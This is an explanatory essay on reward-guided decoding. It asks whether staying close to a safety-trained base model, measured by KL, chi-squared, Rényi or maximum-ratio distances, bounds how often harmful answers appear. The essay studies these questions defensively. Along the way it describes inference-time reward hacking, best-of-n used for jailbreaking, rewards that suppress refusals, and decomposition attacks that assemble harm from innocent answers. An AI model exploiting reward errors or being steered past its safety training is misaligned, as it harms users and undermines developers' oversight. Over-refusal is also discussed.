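# Can reward-guided decoding be kept within a base model's safety limits?

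## What reward-guided decoding is and why the base model serves as its safety reference

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model while it generates text, without changing the model. A separately trained model scores candidate responses, or pieces of them, and the decoder (the procedure that turns a language model's probabilities into text) favours the ones that score well. Researchers also call this inference-time alignment or test-time alignment. Techniques range from generating, say, sixty-four answers and keeping the highest-scoring one to adjusting the probability of every word.

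The base model has usually gone through safety training and refuses most harmful requests. Developers who add a reward want to keep that behaviour. If the base model almost never does harm and guidance changes it only a little, the guided system should almost never do harm either. Whether this holds depends on how "a little" is defined and on who chose the reward.

### Probabilities and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y is therefore a product, in the standard formulation that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives:

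P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible complete response. The harmful responses form the unsafe set, U. The base risk, p, is the probability that the unguided model's response falls in U. The guided risk, q, is the same probability when a reward influences decoding. Both probabilities exist even though nobody can list everything in U in practice.

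A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually train it by having people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then adjusting the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to all of those scores changes nothing. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero that separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

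### Which model counts as the base

Here, "base model" means the frozen model that guidance starts from, which much of the literature calls the reference model. The term causes confusion because, in releases of open models, it normally means a network that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text. Xu and colleagues take the base model to be one that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) allows either a pretrained or a fine-tuned one.

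A raw pretrained model can be much less safe than its instruction-following version. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate training stages. They sent each version the harmful requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and had another language model judge the answers. The judge marked 39.0% of the raw pretrained model's answers as unsafe, against 3.9% for the final instruction-following version. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. An earlier stage of the same training was safer than the final version, with rates of 3.0% and 4.8% respectively. A decoder that matched the raw model exactly would have the same 39.0% unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench. Staying close to the base model can keep a decoder safe only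 if the base model is itself safe, so the base model here is normally a safety-trained one.

### Four families of method

The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n complete responses from the base model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *WebGPT* (2021) for a system that answered questions using a web browser. Their largest version picked the best of 64 answers, and human judges preferred its output to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. According to Lambert, chat products apply related techniques in the "Pro" tiers that use extra computation on each query.

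Best-of-n always picks the response with the highest reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version that also draws n responses but picks one at random, weighting each by exp(reward/β). A very small β reproduces best-of-n, while a very large β makes the choice uniform, which is the same as sampling from the base model.

Exponential reweighting applies the same weights to every possible response, not just to n samples. It multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting distribution optimally balances a high average reward against a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the base model. Nobody can sample from it exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. It serves mostly as an ideal that practical methods approximate, and soft best-of-n converges to it as n grows.

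The last family of methods acts before the response is finished. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a prefix scorer to estimate the reward the base model would earn if it continued an unfinished response, and the decoder raises or lowers the probability of each candidate token accordingly. Xu and colleagues train a reward model that scores tokens directly, so generating each token takes one pass through the base model and one through the reward model.

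All four methods are attractive mainly because they leave the language model's weights unchanged. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that fine-tuning is expensive, can erode general abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. A reward is easier to swap. Xu and colleagues combined separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and adjusted the balance between them for different users at run time. They also used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to steer a language model with 70 billion. Mudgal and colleagues found that a prefix scorer trained for one base model still worked on another. This flexibility also creates the safety problem, because whoever tested the base model may not know which reward someone will later attach to it.

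### Measuring the distance from the base model

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: take the responses that the guided decoder gives, ask how many times likelier each one is under guidance than under the base model, take the logarithm, and average. As a formula, with g for the guided distribution and b for the base,

KL(g ‖ b) = Σ g(y) · ln( g(y) / b(y) ),

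where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In a toy example with three possible responses, the base model gives a helpful answer with probability 0.70, a refusal with 0.2999 and a harmful answer with 0.0001. The table compares the base model with two guided decoders.

| Response | Base model | Decoder A | Decoder B |
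|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 0.7000 | 0.9000 | 0.6956 |
| Refusal | 0.2999 | 0.0999 | 0.2980 |
| Harmful answer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

Decoder A changes a fifth of all responses from refusals to helpful answers and leaves the probability of the harmful answer unchanged. Decoder B barely changes ordinary behaviour but makes the harmful answer 64 times as likely. B is still much closer to the base model by KL divergence, which averages log probability ratios over the decoder's responses. A response that is still rare after its probability has multiplied therefore adds little to the total. The harmful answer contributes 0.0064 × ln 64, or about 0.027, and the small decreases in the probability of other responses partly offset this.

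KL divergence does rise sharply when a rare response becomes common. A decoder that gave the harmful answer every time would have a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, from the base model. That looks large, though perhaps not large enough to rule the decoder out. Mudgal and colleagues limited their experiments to values below 10 because, they said, models beyond that point show significant signs of overfitting, and 9.2 would have fallen within that range.

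### The argument from closeness

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue for keeping a model close to a trusted base model. They discuss reinforcement learning, where training changes the weights and a KL penalty keeps the new model near the base, but the reasoning also applies to decoding. If a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base model, they write, the penalty ensures that it will "remain very unlikely". Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, similarly say that a small KL divergence is desirable because it implies that the reference model's abilities are largely preserved.

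Spelled out for decoding, the argument has four premises.

1. The base risk is small: on the prompts that matter, the unguided model rarely gives a response in U.
2. The guided distribution is close to the base distribution, on some stated measure of distance.
3. Closeness on that measure carries over to rare harm, so that a small p and a small distance together force a small q.
4. The decoder as implemented, with its finite samples and learned scorers, really has the closeness that the analysis credits to it.

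If all four conditions hold, the guided risk is small. This conclusion does not assume that the reward is good, which makes the argument both attractive and demanding.

Cohen and colleagues themselves criticise the use of the base model as a safety reference. A base model predicts what trusted people would write. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor does not know enough to rule out things those people would never do, so it has to give them some probability. An optimiser can then find those things and make them more likely. Closeness to the base model is therefore a weaker constraint than closeness to the people whose behaviour it learned to predict.

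The second and third premises are in tension. A decoder can easily satisfy a loose measure of distance, but such a measure provides little information about rare events, as decoder B shows for KL divergence. A strict measure, such as a cap on how many times more likely any response can become than it was under the base model, limits rare harm almost by definition, but the decoder must then meet the cap on every response, including those nobody has examined.

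A running system can differ widely from the formula it is based on. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on expected harm for whole responses, but they acknowledge that it becomes a heuristic once a decoder applies the same score token by token. Measurements can also mislead. In one of the training runs that Latif and colleagues report, the logged divergence stayed below about 0.002, but the software computed it with a safety instruction in the prompt, and the model's users would chat without one. The researchers say the logged values therefore put no limit on how far the unsafe rate could change in plain chat.

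### Why an arbitrary reward is the hard case

The base model is needed as an anchor mainly because real rewards are imperfect measures of what people want, including safety, and they fall short in different ways.

A reward model may make errors, and reward hacking occurs when the decoder raises the score by exploiting them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The more candidates the decoder compares, the more likely the top score belongs to a response the reward model overrates. In the paper's experiments, true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, even while the reward model's score kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for standard best-of-n.

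A reward may not measure safety at all. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, purely to test their method. Optimising such a reward can still affect safety. If refusals are short and compliant answers are long, a decoder that favours length will produce fewer refusals. Chittepu and colleagues point out that existing methods optimise a single score fixed in advance, so safety counts only if someone has included it in that score and weighted it by hand.

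The reward may also favor harmful outputs. Beirami and colleagues list jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety training, among the existing uses of best-of-n. And if users can set their own weights on a harmlessness reward, a negative weight would turn it into a reward for harm, unless the service blocks it. A guarantee for arbitrary rewards has to hold in these cases too, so it can rely only on the base model and on how the decoder works.

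With the same base model, prompt and n, the choice of reward can make harmful responses much rarer or much more common. Suppose the base risk on some prompt is p = 1 in 10,000, a round figure well below the rates that Latif and colleagues measured on harmful requests, and the decoder uses best-of-n with n = 64, as the largest WebGPT system did. Over a million responses to that prompt, the unguided model would give about 100 harmful ones. If the reward's scores are unrelated to harm, the number stays at about 100. If the reward ranks every harmful response below every safe one, the number falls to practically zero, because all 64 draws would have to be harmful. If the reward ranks every harmful response above every safe one, the number rises to about 6,400, because one harmful draw among the 64 is enough.

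## What staying inside the safety envelope could mean

The best-of-64 decoder made harmful responses 64 times as common, raising them from 100 per million to about 6,400 per million. Whether it stayed within the base model's safety limits depends on how those limits are defined. The decoder did if the limits require only that the base model could have given every response, or that under 1% of responses be harmful, but not if they require harmful responses to be no more common than in the base model.

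The table lists four conditions that could each count as staying inside the envelope on a single prompt. b(S) is the probability that the base model gives a response in some set S, and g(S) is the same probability under guidance.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No new responses | If b(y) = 0, then g(y) = 0, for every response y |
| No added risk | g(S) ≤ b(S), for every set S |
| K-fold limit | g(S) ≤ K · b(S), for every set S |
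| Fixed ceiling | g(U) ≤ ε, for a named unsafe set U and a chosen ε |

A fifth distinction cuts across the table, because a decoder may meet a condition on every prompt or only on average over many prompts.

### No new responses

A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*, so does every finite response. A 200-token response in which each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, but the base model could in principle generate it. A guided decoder could therefore generate that response every time and still meet the condition that it generate only what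 the base model could.

Wu and colleagues encountered the same difficulty when studying reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the base model solved 12% at the first attempt and the trained model 96%, yet both solved all of them when allowed 2,048 attempts per puzzle. Training had made an existing ability reliable, and a reward could likewise make a model reliably give a harmful answer that it previously gave only rarely. They measured what a model can do by counting the questions it answered correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples. Any single long response is extremely unlikely, whether harmful or harmless, so a safety version of that test would have to add up the probabilities of all the harmful responses, which requires a definition of harm.

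The condition rules out more when the decoder cuts tokens off. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes truncation sampling, which gives zero probability to every token outside a chosen subset of the vocabulary. In the common top-p version, the decoder keeps the most probable tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, say 95%, and drops the rest. It drops tokens because they are unlikely, whether or not they are harmful. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which the language model GPT-2 assigns 96% probability to "is". A 95% cut-off then removes "was", an ordinary continuation.

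Small differences in the base model would matter a lot on a harmful request. If the base model assigned 99% probability to the first word of a refusal, the same cut-off would remove every compliant opening, and best-of-n could never return one. At 94%, a compliant opening could survive the cut-off, and a reward could make it nearly certain to be chosen.

### No added risk

Requiring that no set of responses become more likely rules out guidance altogether, even though it sounds like the natural meaning of "no less safe than the base model".

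Suppose g(S) ≤ b(S) for every set S. Pick any S and let S′ be all the other responses. The condition applies to S′ as well, so g(S′) ≤ b(S′). If the decoder always answers, the probabilities of S and S′ sum to 1 under both models, and

g(S) = 1 − g(S′) ≥ 1 − b(S′) = b(S).

So g(S) is at most b(S) and at least b(S), which makes them equal. Since S can be any single response, the guided distribution is identical to the base distribution. Guidance moves probability from some responses to others, and a condition on every set prevents any response from gaining probability, even if it is a better answer.

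The proof fails if the decoder may abstain, meaning that it returns nothing. (A refusal is different because it is a response the model writes.) If the decoder abstains with probability a, g(S) and g(S′) sum to 1 − a, so both can fall. In the earlier toy example, a decoder could withhold most of the refusals, cutting their probability from 0.2999 to 0.05 and abstaining with probability 0.2499. No response becomes more likely, but the share of helpful answers among those users receive rises from 70% to about 93%.

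The harmful share of those answers has risen too, by a third, to 0.0001/0.7501. In general, a decoder that adds no risk to any set can still multiply the risk among answered requests by up to 1/(1 − a). At the extreme, a decoder that withheld everything except the harmful answer would abstain 99.99% of the time and meet the condition exactly, even though every answer it gave would be harmful.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, state this trade-off as an equation. They count abstention as safe and show that the worst-case risk multiplier equals the probability of answering times the multiplier among the answers given. Their method combines several models and abstains when they don't agree enough. The protection from abstaining disappears if the user or the software retries until an answer comes. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright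 Protection for Generative Models*, analysed a decoder that retries in this way, redrawing until a draft passes a test. If half the drafts pass, the limit they can prove is twice as loose as the one the test applies to each draft.

### A K-fold limit

Allowing K to exceed 1 lets guidance make some answers more likely than they are under the base model. Decoder A in the earlier toy example raised the probability of helpful answers from 0.70 to 0.90, which requires a K of only about 1.29. Decoder B, which was closer to the base model by KL divergence, requires a K of 64.

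A decoder can meet this condition without any definition of harm. If g(y) ≤ K · b(y) for each response y, then summing over any set S gives g(S) ≤ K · b(S). This includes the unsafe set U, whatever it contains, so q ≤ Kp. Vyas and colleagues used this argument to limit copying, applying it to the set of outputs that resemble a particular copyrighted work. Kalai and colleagues wanted it for harms that nobody can spot by inspection, such as an ordinary-looking image that encodes a stolen credit card number. The limit covers those images because it holds for every set, including sets that no one can list.

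The weakness of the limit is that it is relative to the base model's risk. On a prompt where the base model complies half the time, K = 2 allows the guided decoder to comply every time. More generally, the limit has no effect once the base risk p reaches 1/K, which is about 1.6% for K = 64. On a prompt with a base risk of 3.9%, the overall rate Latif and colleagues measured for the final OLMo model, K = 64 would permit a guided risk of 100%.

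Vyas and colleagues discuss an equivalent case, in which a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in a copyrighted passage. Even a model never trained on the passage will reproduce it, so their condition holds but does not prevent the copying. They consider this reasonable, since a word processor is not to blame for what someone pastes into it. The argument is persuasive for copyright, where the question is whether the model's training caused the copying, but it applies poorly to safety. A K-fold limit does measure how much harm guidance has added, which helps determine whether the reward is responsible, but dangerous instructions are just as dangerous if the base model would have given them anyway.

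### A fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling limits the harm itself. To use one, somebody has to say what counts as harm.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, studied chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as a health adviser that should never help with tax fraud. They define a set of forbidden responses and seek a limit that holds for every prompt, including hostile ones. Their decoder compares each draft with a small model trained only on the permitted subject. A clever prompt can loosen a limit of K times the base risk p by raising p, but it cannot loosen this limit, because the small model never sees the user's prompt.

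For example, they suggest a ceiling of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, if its operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year.

That ceiling applies to each forbidden response separately. Adding up the limits over the whole forbidden set is impractical, because the set grows exponentially with response length and nobody can describe it precisely, so developers check a finite collection of examples. But the whole set can be far more probable than any single response in it. If a forbidden answer had a million wordings, each with probability 10⁻⁹, their total probability would be 1 in 1,000, and an attacker who sent ten requests a second could expect a forbidden answer every 100 seconds. Developers can use a learned model to recognise harm beyond the listed examples, but the ceiling's reliability then depends on how accurately that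 model identifies harm.

A fixed ceiling can also be stricter than the base model's behaviour. If the base model complies with harmful requests half the time and the ceiling is 1%, the unguided model already fails, so the decoder has to make it safer. If the base risk p is low enough, limiting the guided model to K times that risk also keeps it within the ceiling. With K = 64 and a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, p must be no more than about 1 in 64,000.

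### On average or on every prompt

A limit on average harm is easier to enforce and test than a limit on every response, and research on safety training has often used the average instead. *Safe RLHF* (2023) replaced a requirement that every response be safe, which is hard to guarantee, with a limit on the expected value of a learned harm score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also enforces safety only in expectation, on the grounds that a worst-case rule would make the optimisation brittle.

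In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for the problem of safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in a model's average cost. In their example, a cost above zero means an answer is unsafe, and a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though its second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was already acceptable, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average did not make it safer, but penalising each unsafe answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

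Probabilities cannot go below zero, so an extremely safe answer cannot cancel an unsafe one in this way, but averaging across prompts can still hide a large change on one of them. Suppose the base risk is 10% on one prompt and 0.01% on another, and guidance leaves the first unchanged but raises the second to 5%. The average risk rises about 1.5-fold, while the risk on the second prompt rises 500-fold. Anyone who finds that prompt can keep using it, so the average is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse.

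### A reward that dislikes refusals

Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests, so developers have good reason to discourage refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training reward for harmless prompts that averages two scores, one from a general reward model and one from a language model that judges how strongly an answer refuses. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) goes further with a benchmark of 166 prompts that leading models usually refuse, drawn from 32 categories. Fewer refusals earn a higher score in all but three categories, and the exceptions include suicide and self-harm.

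A reward model can acquire the same preference without anyone intending it. *RewardBench* (2024) tested whether reward models score a refusal above a compliant answer when the request is dangerous. UltraRM-13b did so on only 18% of such prompts. Training for harmlessness alone produces the opposite fault. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that small reward models trained this way preferred the refusal on about 96% of dangerous prompts, but preferred the answer on only about 6% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the dangerous prompts, models trained on both goals kept only about 43% of the correct judgements that at least one of the single-goal models had made.

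Suppose that on a dangerous request the base model refuses 98% of the time, gives safe general information 1% of the time and gives harmful instructions 1% of the time. The reward function scores refusals very low and the other two answers equally. Strong exponential reweighting removes nearly all the refusals and leaves the other answers at about 50% each. Harmful instructions become about fifty times as likely, even though the reward function scores them no higher than safe information.

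This decoder gives no new responses and stays within a 64-fold limit, but it fails the test of no added risk and exceeds a 1% ceiling on this prompt. If only one prompt in 1,000 is like this and the rest carry no risk, its average risk is 0.05%, which is below a 1% ceiling.

Lowering K would help here, but it would also prevent the developers from correcting mistaken refusals. With K = 2, a harmless question that the base model answers 10% of the time could get an answer at most 20% of the time. The limit applies equally to mistaken and justified refusals because it contains no definition of harm.

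### Harm assembled from harmless answers

All of these conditions apply to one response at a time. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) studies attackers who split a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones and put the answers together themselves. If U contains only responses that are harmful on their own, it contains none of these answers, so a decoder could meet a ceiling of zero while the attacker collects everything they need. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their set-based definition misses harm that arises over several interactions.

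A K-fold limit on each response also weakens as responses accumulate. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves this for the copyright condition that Vyas and colleagues proposed. In a simplified version of the proof, a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. A second model answers prompt number i with the i-th binary digit of a secret file. The second model gives each of its answers probability 1, and the safe model gives the same answer probability 1/2, so the second model never exceeds a twofold limit. After 1,000 prompts, the user has 1,000 digits of the file, which the safe model would have produced with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

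One remedy is to treat a whole conversation as the response and define harmful sets of conversations. A limit of K per response then becomes a limit of Kᵐ over m responses, so K = 2 allows a factor of about a million over 20 responses. The base risk also covers the whole conversation, and it may be close to 1 even without a reward if the base model readily answers each of the innocent-looking questions. A decoder that adds no risk would still reproduce that base risk.

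## Which measures of distance from the base model limit rare harm

The third premise of the argument from closeness is that a small distance from the base model keeps rare harm rare. This is true for only some measures of distance. In the earlier toy example, the choice of measure determines whether the decoder closer to the base model is A, which turned refusals into helpful answers, or B, which made a harmful answer 64 times as likely.

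| Distance from the base model | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.116 | 0.020 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Maximum probability ratio | 1.29 | 64 |

Total variation is the amount of probability that guidance moves from some responses to others. B is much closer to the base model by total variation and KL divergence, but A is much closer by chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio.

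Each measure gives a limit on the guided risk q for a given base risk p. The running example keeps p at 1 in 10,000 and uses the distances that best-of-64 can reach. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives formulas for these distances that depend only on n, the number of samples. For best-of-64, they give a chi-squared divergence of about 31 and a KL divergence of about 3.17 nats, and the maximum ratio is 64.

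### The maximum ratio and chi-squared divergence

The K-fold limit already gives q ≤ Kp, so with K = 64 the guided risk is at most 0.0064.

Chi-squared divergence replaces the largest ratio with an average. Write w(y) = g(y)/b(y) for the factor by which guidance changes the probability of response y. Then

χ²(g ‖ b) = Σ b(y) · (w(y) − 1)².

Squaring makes large ratios count heavily, even on responses the base model rarely gives. To get a limit on harm, let u(y) be 1 if y is in the unsafe set and 0 otherwise, so that the average of u is p under the base model and q under guidance. The average of w − 1 under the base model is zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. It follows that

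q − p = Σ b(y) · (w(y) − 1) · (u(y) − p).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares of its two factors. The first factor has a mean square of χ² and the second has a mean square of p(1 − p), so

q ≤ p + √(χ² · p(1 − p)).

For the running example, this gives 0.0001 + √(31.25 × 0.0001), or about 0.056. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove this inequality in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* for decoders that first discard the responses a safety filter rejects, with the filtered base model as the reference. Their version also limits how far guidance can lower the risk.

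The chi-squared limit of 0.056 is nearly nine times the maximum-ratio limit, and that factor grows as harm gets rarer. Dividing p by 100 divides the maximum-ratio limit by 100, but divides the chi-squared limit by only about 10, because p is under a square root.

### What KL divergence allows

The argument for KL divergence begins by throwing away detail. Replace every response with one of two labels, "harmful" or "safe". The data-processing inequality says that relabelling of this kind can never increase the divergence between two distributions, since labels contain no more information than the responses themselves. Therefore

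q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(g ‖ b).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, turn this into a simple limit on q. The terms q · ln q and (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) add up to no less than −ln 2, and the term containing ln(1 − p) only increases the left side. Dropping that term leaves q · ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ KL, so

q ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

With a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, the limit on the probability of a harmful response is 3.87/9.21, or about 0.42. The base model gives 100 harmful responses in a million, and a decoder at this distance could give about 420,000.

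This limit is weak even though its proof is nearly exact. A decoder C could multiply the probability of every harmful response by about 4,185 and the probability of every safe response by about 0.58. Its guided risk would be 0.418, and its KL divergence from the base model would be 3.17 nats, the same as the formula gives for best-of-64. Best-of-64 can't behave like C, because it can't make any response more than 64 times as likely. But someone who knows only that a decoder has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats can't tell which of the two they have. Any proof that rules out C must use some other fact about the decoder.

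The logarithm of C's probability ratio is about 8.3 on harmful responses and −0.5 on safe ones, and it averages 3.17 over the responses C gives. C and best-of-64 are easy to tell apart by chi-squared divergence, which is about 1,750 for C and 31 for best-of-64. A decoder can also reach the chi-squared limit exactly. If it multiplied the probabilities of harmful responses by 560 and scaled down all the others equally, it would have a divergence of 31 and a guided risk of 0.056.

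Decoder B is the same kind of extreme case at a smaller distance. It changed the probabilities of all safe responses by one common factor, so no decoder with its KL divergence of 0.020 nats can have a guided risk above 0.0064. On this prompt, a limit on KL divergence can therefore protect as well as a maximum ratio of 64, but only if the limit is about 1/150 of the divergence of best-of-64.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion about training. They prove that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a reward learned from a fixed set of human preferences, and they add a chi-squared penalty to it. Suppose rewards range from 0 to R and β is the strength of the penalty. The best model under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely. With both penalties, the maximum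 is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. If R/β is 10, those figures are about 22,000 and about 11. (Their definition of chi-squared divergence includes a factor of one half, so the 31 in the running example would be about 16 in their units.)

### The family that connects them

Rényi divergences form a family that includes KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio, the last two in logarithmic form. Each member has an order α greater than 1:

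D_α(g ‖ b) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ b(y) · w(y)^α.

Raising the ratio w to a higher power gives large ratios more weight. As α falls towards 1, the result approaches KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it approaches ln K. The limit on guided risk is

q ≤ (exp(D_α) · p)^((α − 1)/α).

*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), a paper on limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person, contains the proof. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz to powers other than 2.

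The exponent (α − 1)/α determines how much a low base risk lowers the bound. It is 1/2 at order 2, 9/10 at order 10, and close to 1 at very high orders. *Renyi Differential Privacy* gives an example with a divergence of 0.1 at order 10. An event with probability 0.5 can rise to at most 0.586, which is 1.17 times as likely. An event with probability 0.001 can become up to 2.18 times as likely, and one with probability 10⁻⁶ up to 4.36 times as likely. *Renyi Differential Privacy* describes this kind of guarantee as harder to apply than a maximum ratio, because people need an estimate of the base risk to decide whether the increase is tolerable.

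At order 1, which is KL divergence, the exponent is zero, so the formula gives a limit of 1 whatever the base risk. KL divergence gives a limit below 1 only through the separate two-label argument.

If a decoder's Rényi divergence from the base model is known at every order, an analyst can compute the limit on the probability of harm at each order and use the lowest, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) does for general probability models. For best-of-64 in the running example, the lowest limit is 0.00639, at an order of about 430. The exact worst case, in which the reward ranks every harmful response above every harmless one, is 0.00638.

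The table shows the limits at the distances best-of-64 can reach, for the base risk in the running example and for a base risk 100 times smaller.

| Measure | Distance of best-of-64 | Limit on q | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 64 | Kp | 0.0064 | 0.000064 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 3.90 | (exp(D) · p)^0.9 | 0.0084 | 0.00013 |
| Chi-squared | 31 | p + √(χ² · p(1 − p)) | 0.056 | 0.0056 |
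| KL | 3.17 nats | (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Total variation | 0.92 | p + TV | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Developers may want to start from the risk they can accept and ask how safe the base model has to be. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) states the Rényi inequality in a form that answers this:

p ≥ q^(α/(α − 1)) · exp(−D_α).

To stay within the earlier ceiling of 1 in 1,000, developers who know that the maximum ratio is 64 need a base risk of at most 1 in 64,000. If they know only the chi-squared divergence, they need a base risk of about 1 in 31 million. If they know only the KL divergence, the two-label inequality requires a base risk of about 10⁻¹³⁸², which no amount of testing could establish.

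### Total variation and Pinsker's inequality

Total variation limits the guided risk q to at most p + TV, where p is the base risk, because the unsafe set cannot gain more probability than guidance moves. Best-of-64 can move 92% of the probability, so the limit is 0.92. Even a distance of 0.01 would allow the guided risk to reach 0.0101, about a hundred times the base risk of 0.0001. Total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of how likely the outputs that gain it were under the base model.

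Cohen and colleagues also prove that when a system maximises reward subject to a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability, even if the base model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. If the reward ranks the wrong action highest, the system shifts as much probability to that action as the limit allows.

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence: TV ≤ √(KL/2). At 3.17 nats the bound is 1.26, which sets no limit because probabilities can't exceed 1. At decoder B's distance of 0.020 nats the bound is about 0.10, well above B's actual guided risk of 0.0064. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof of a sharper version that accounts for the rarity of the event. For small p it is q ≤ p + √(KL/ln(1/p)). In the running example this gives 0.59, which is still looser than the 0.42 from the two-label argument.

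### A limit on average harm

Harm can also be measured by degree, using a cost c(y) that is higher for more harmful responses. Mroueh proves a limit on how much reward any method can gain at a given KL divergence, and the same mathematics applies to any score, including c(y).

The result assumes that the cost has light tails under the base model, meaning that extreme values are very rare. The precise condition is called sub-Gaussian. If m is the average cost under the base model, there must be some σ such that, for every number λ,

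Σ b(y) · exp(λ(c(y) − m)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

A bell-shaped distribution meets this condition with σ equal to its standard deviation. The proof uses a standard fact about KL divergence, the Donsker–Varadhan formula. It implies that λ times the increase in average cost is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the sum above. Therefore

increase in average cost ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every positive λ, and the best choice, λ = √(2 · KL)/σ, gives

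increase in average cost ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

At a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, the average cost can rise by at most 2.52σ, whatever the reward. Mroueh shows that if the tails are heavier, so that extreme costs become rarer only at an exponential rate, the limit gains an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

A decoder can often give unsafe responses even if its average cost rises by less than 2.52σ. Suppose the base model's costs are normally distributed with mean −6 and standard deviation 1, and a response is unsafe if its cost is above zero. About one base model response in a billion is then unsafe. A decoder with a KL divergence of 3.17 nats from the base model could give unsafe responses about 18% of the time while its average cost rose only to about −4.9, well below the permitted −3.48.

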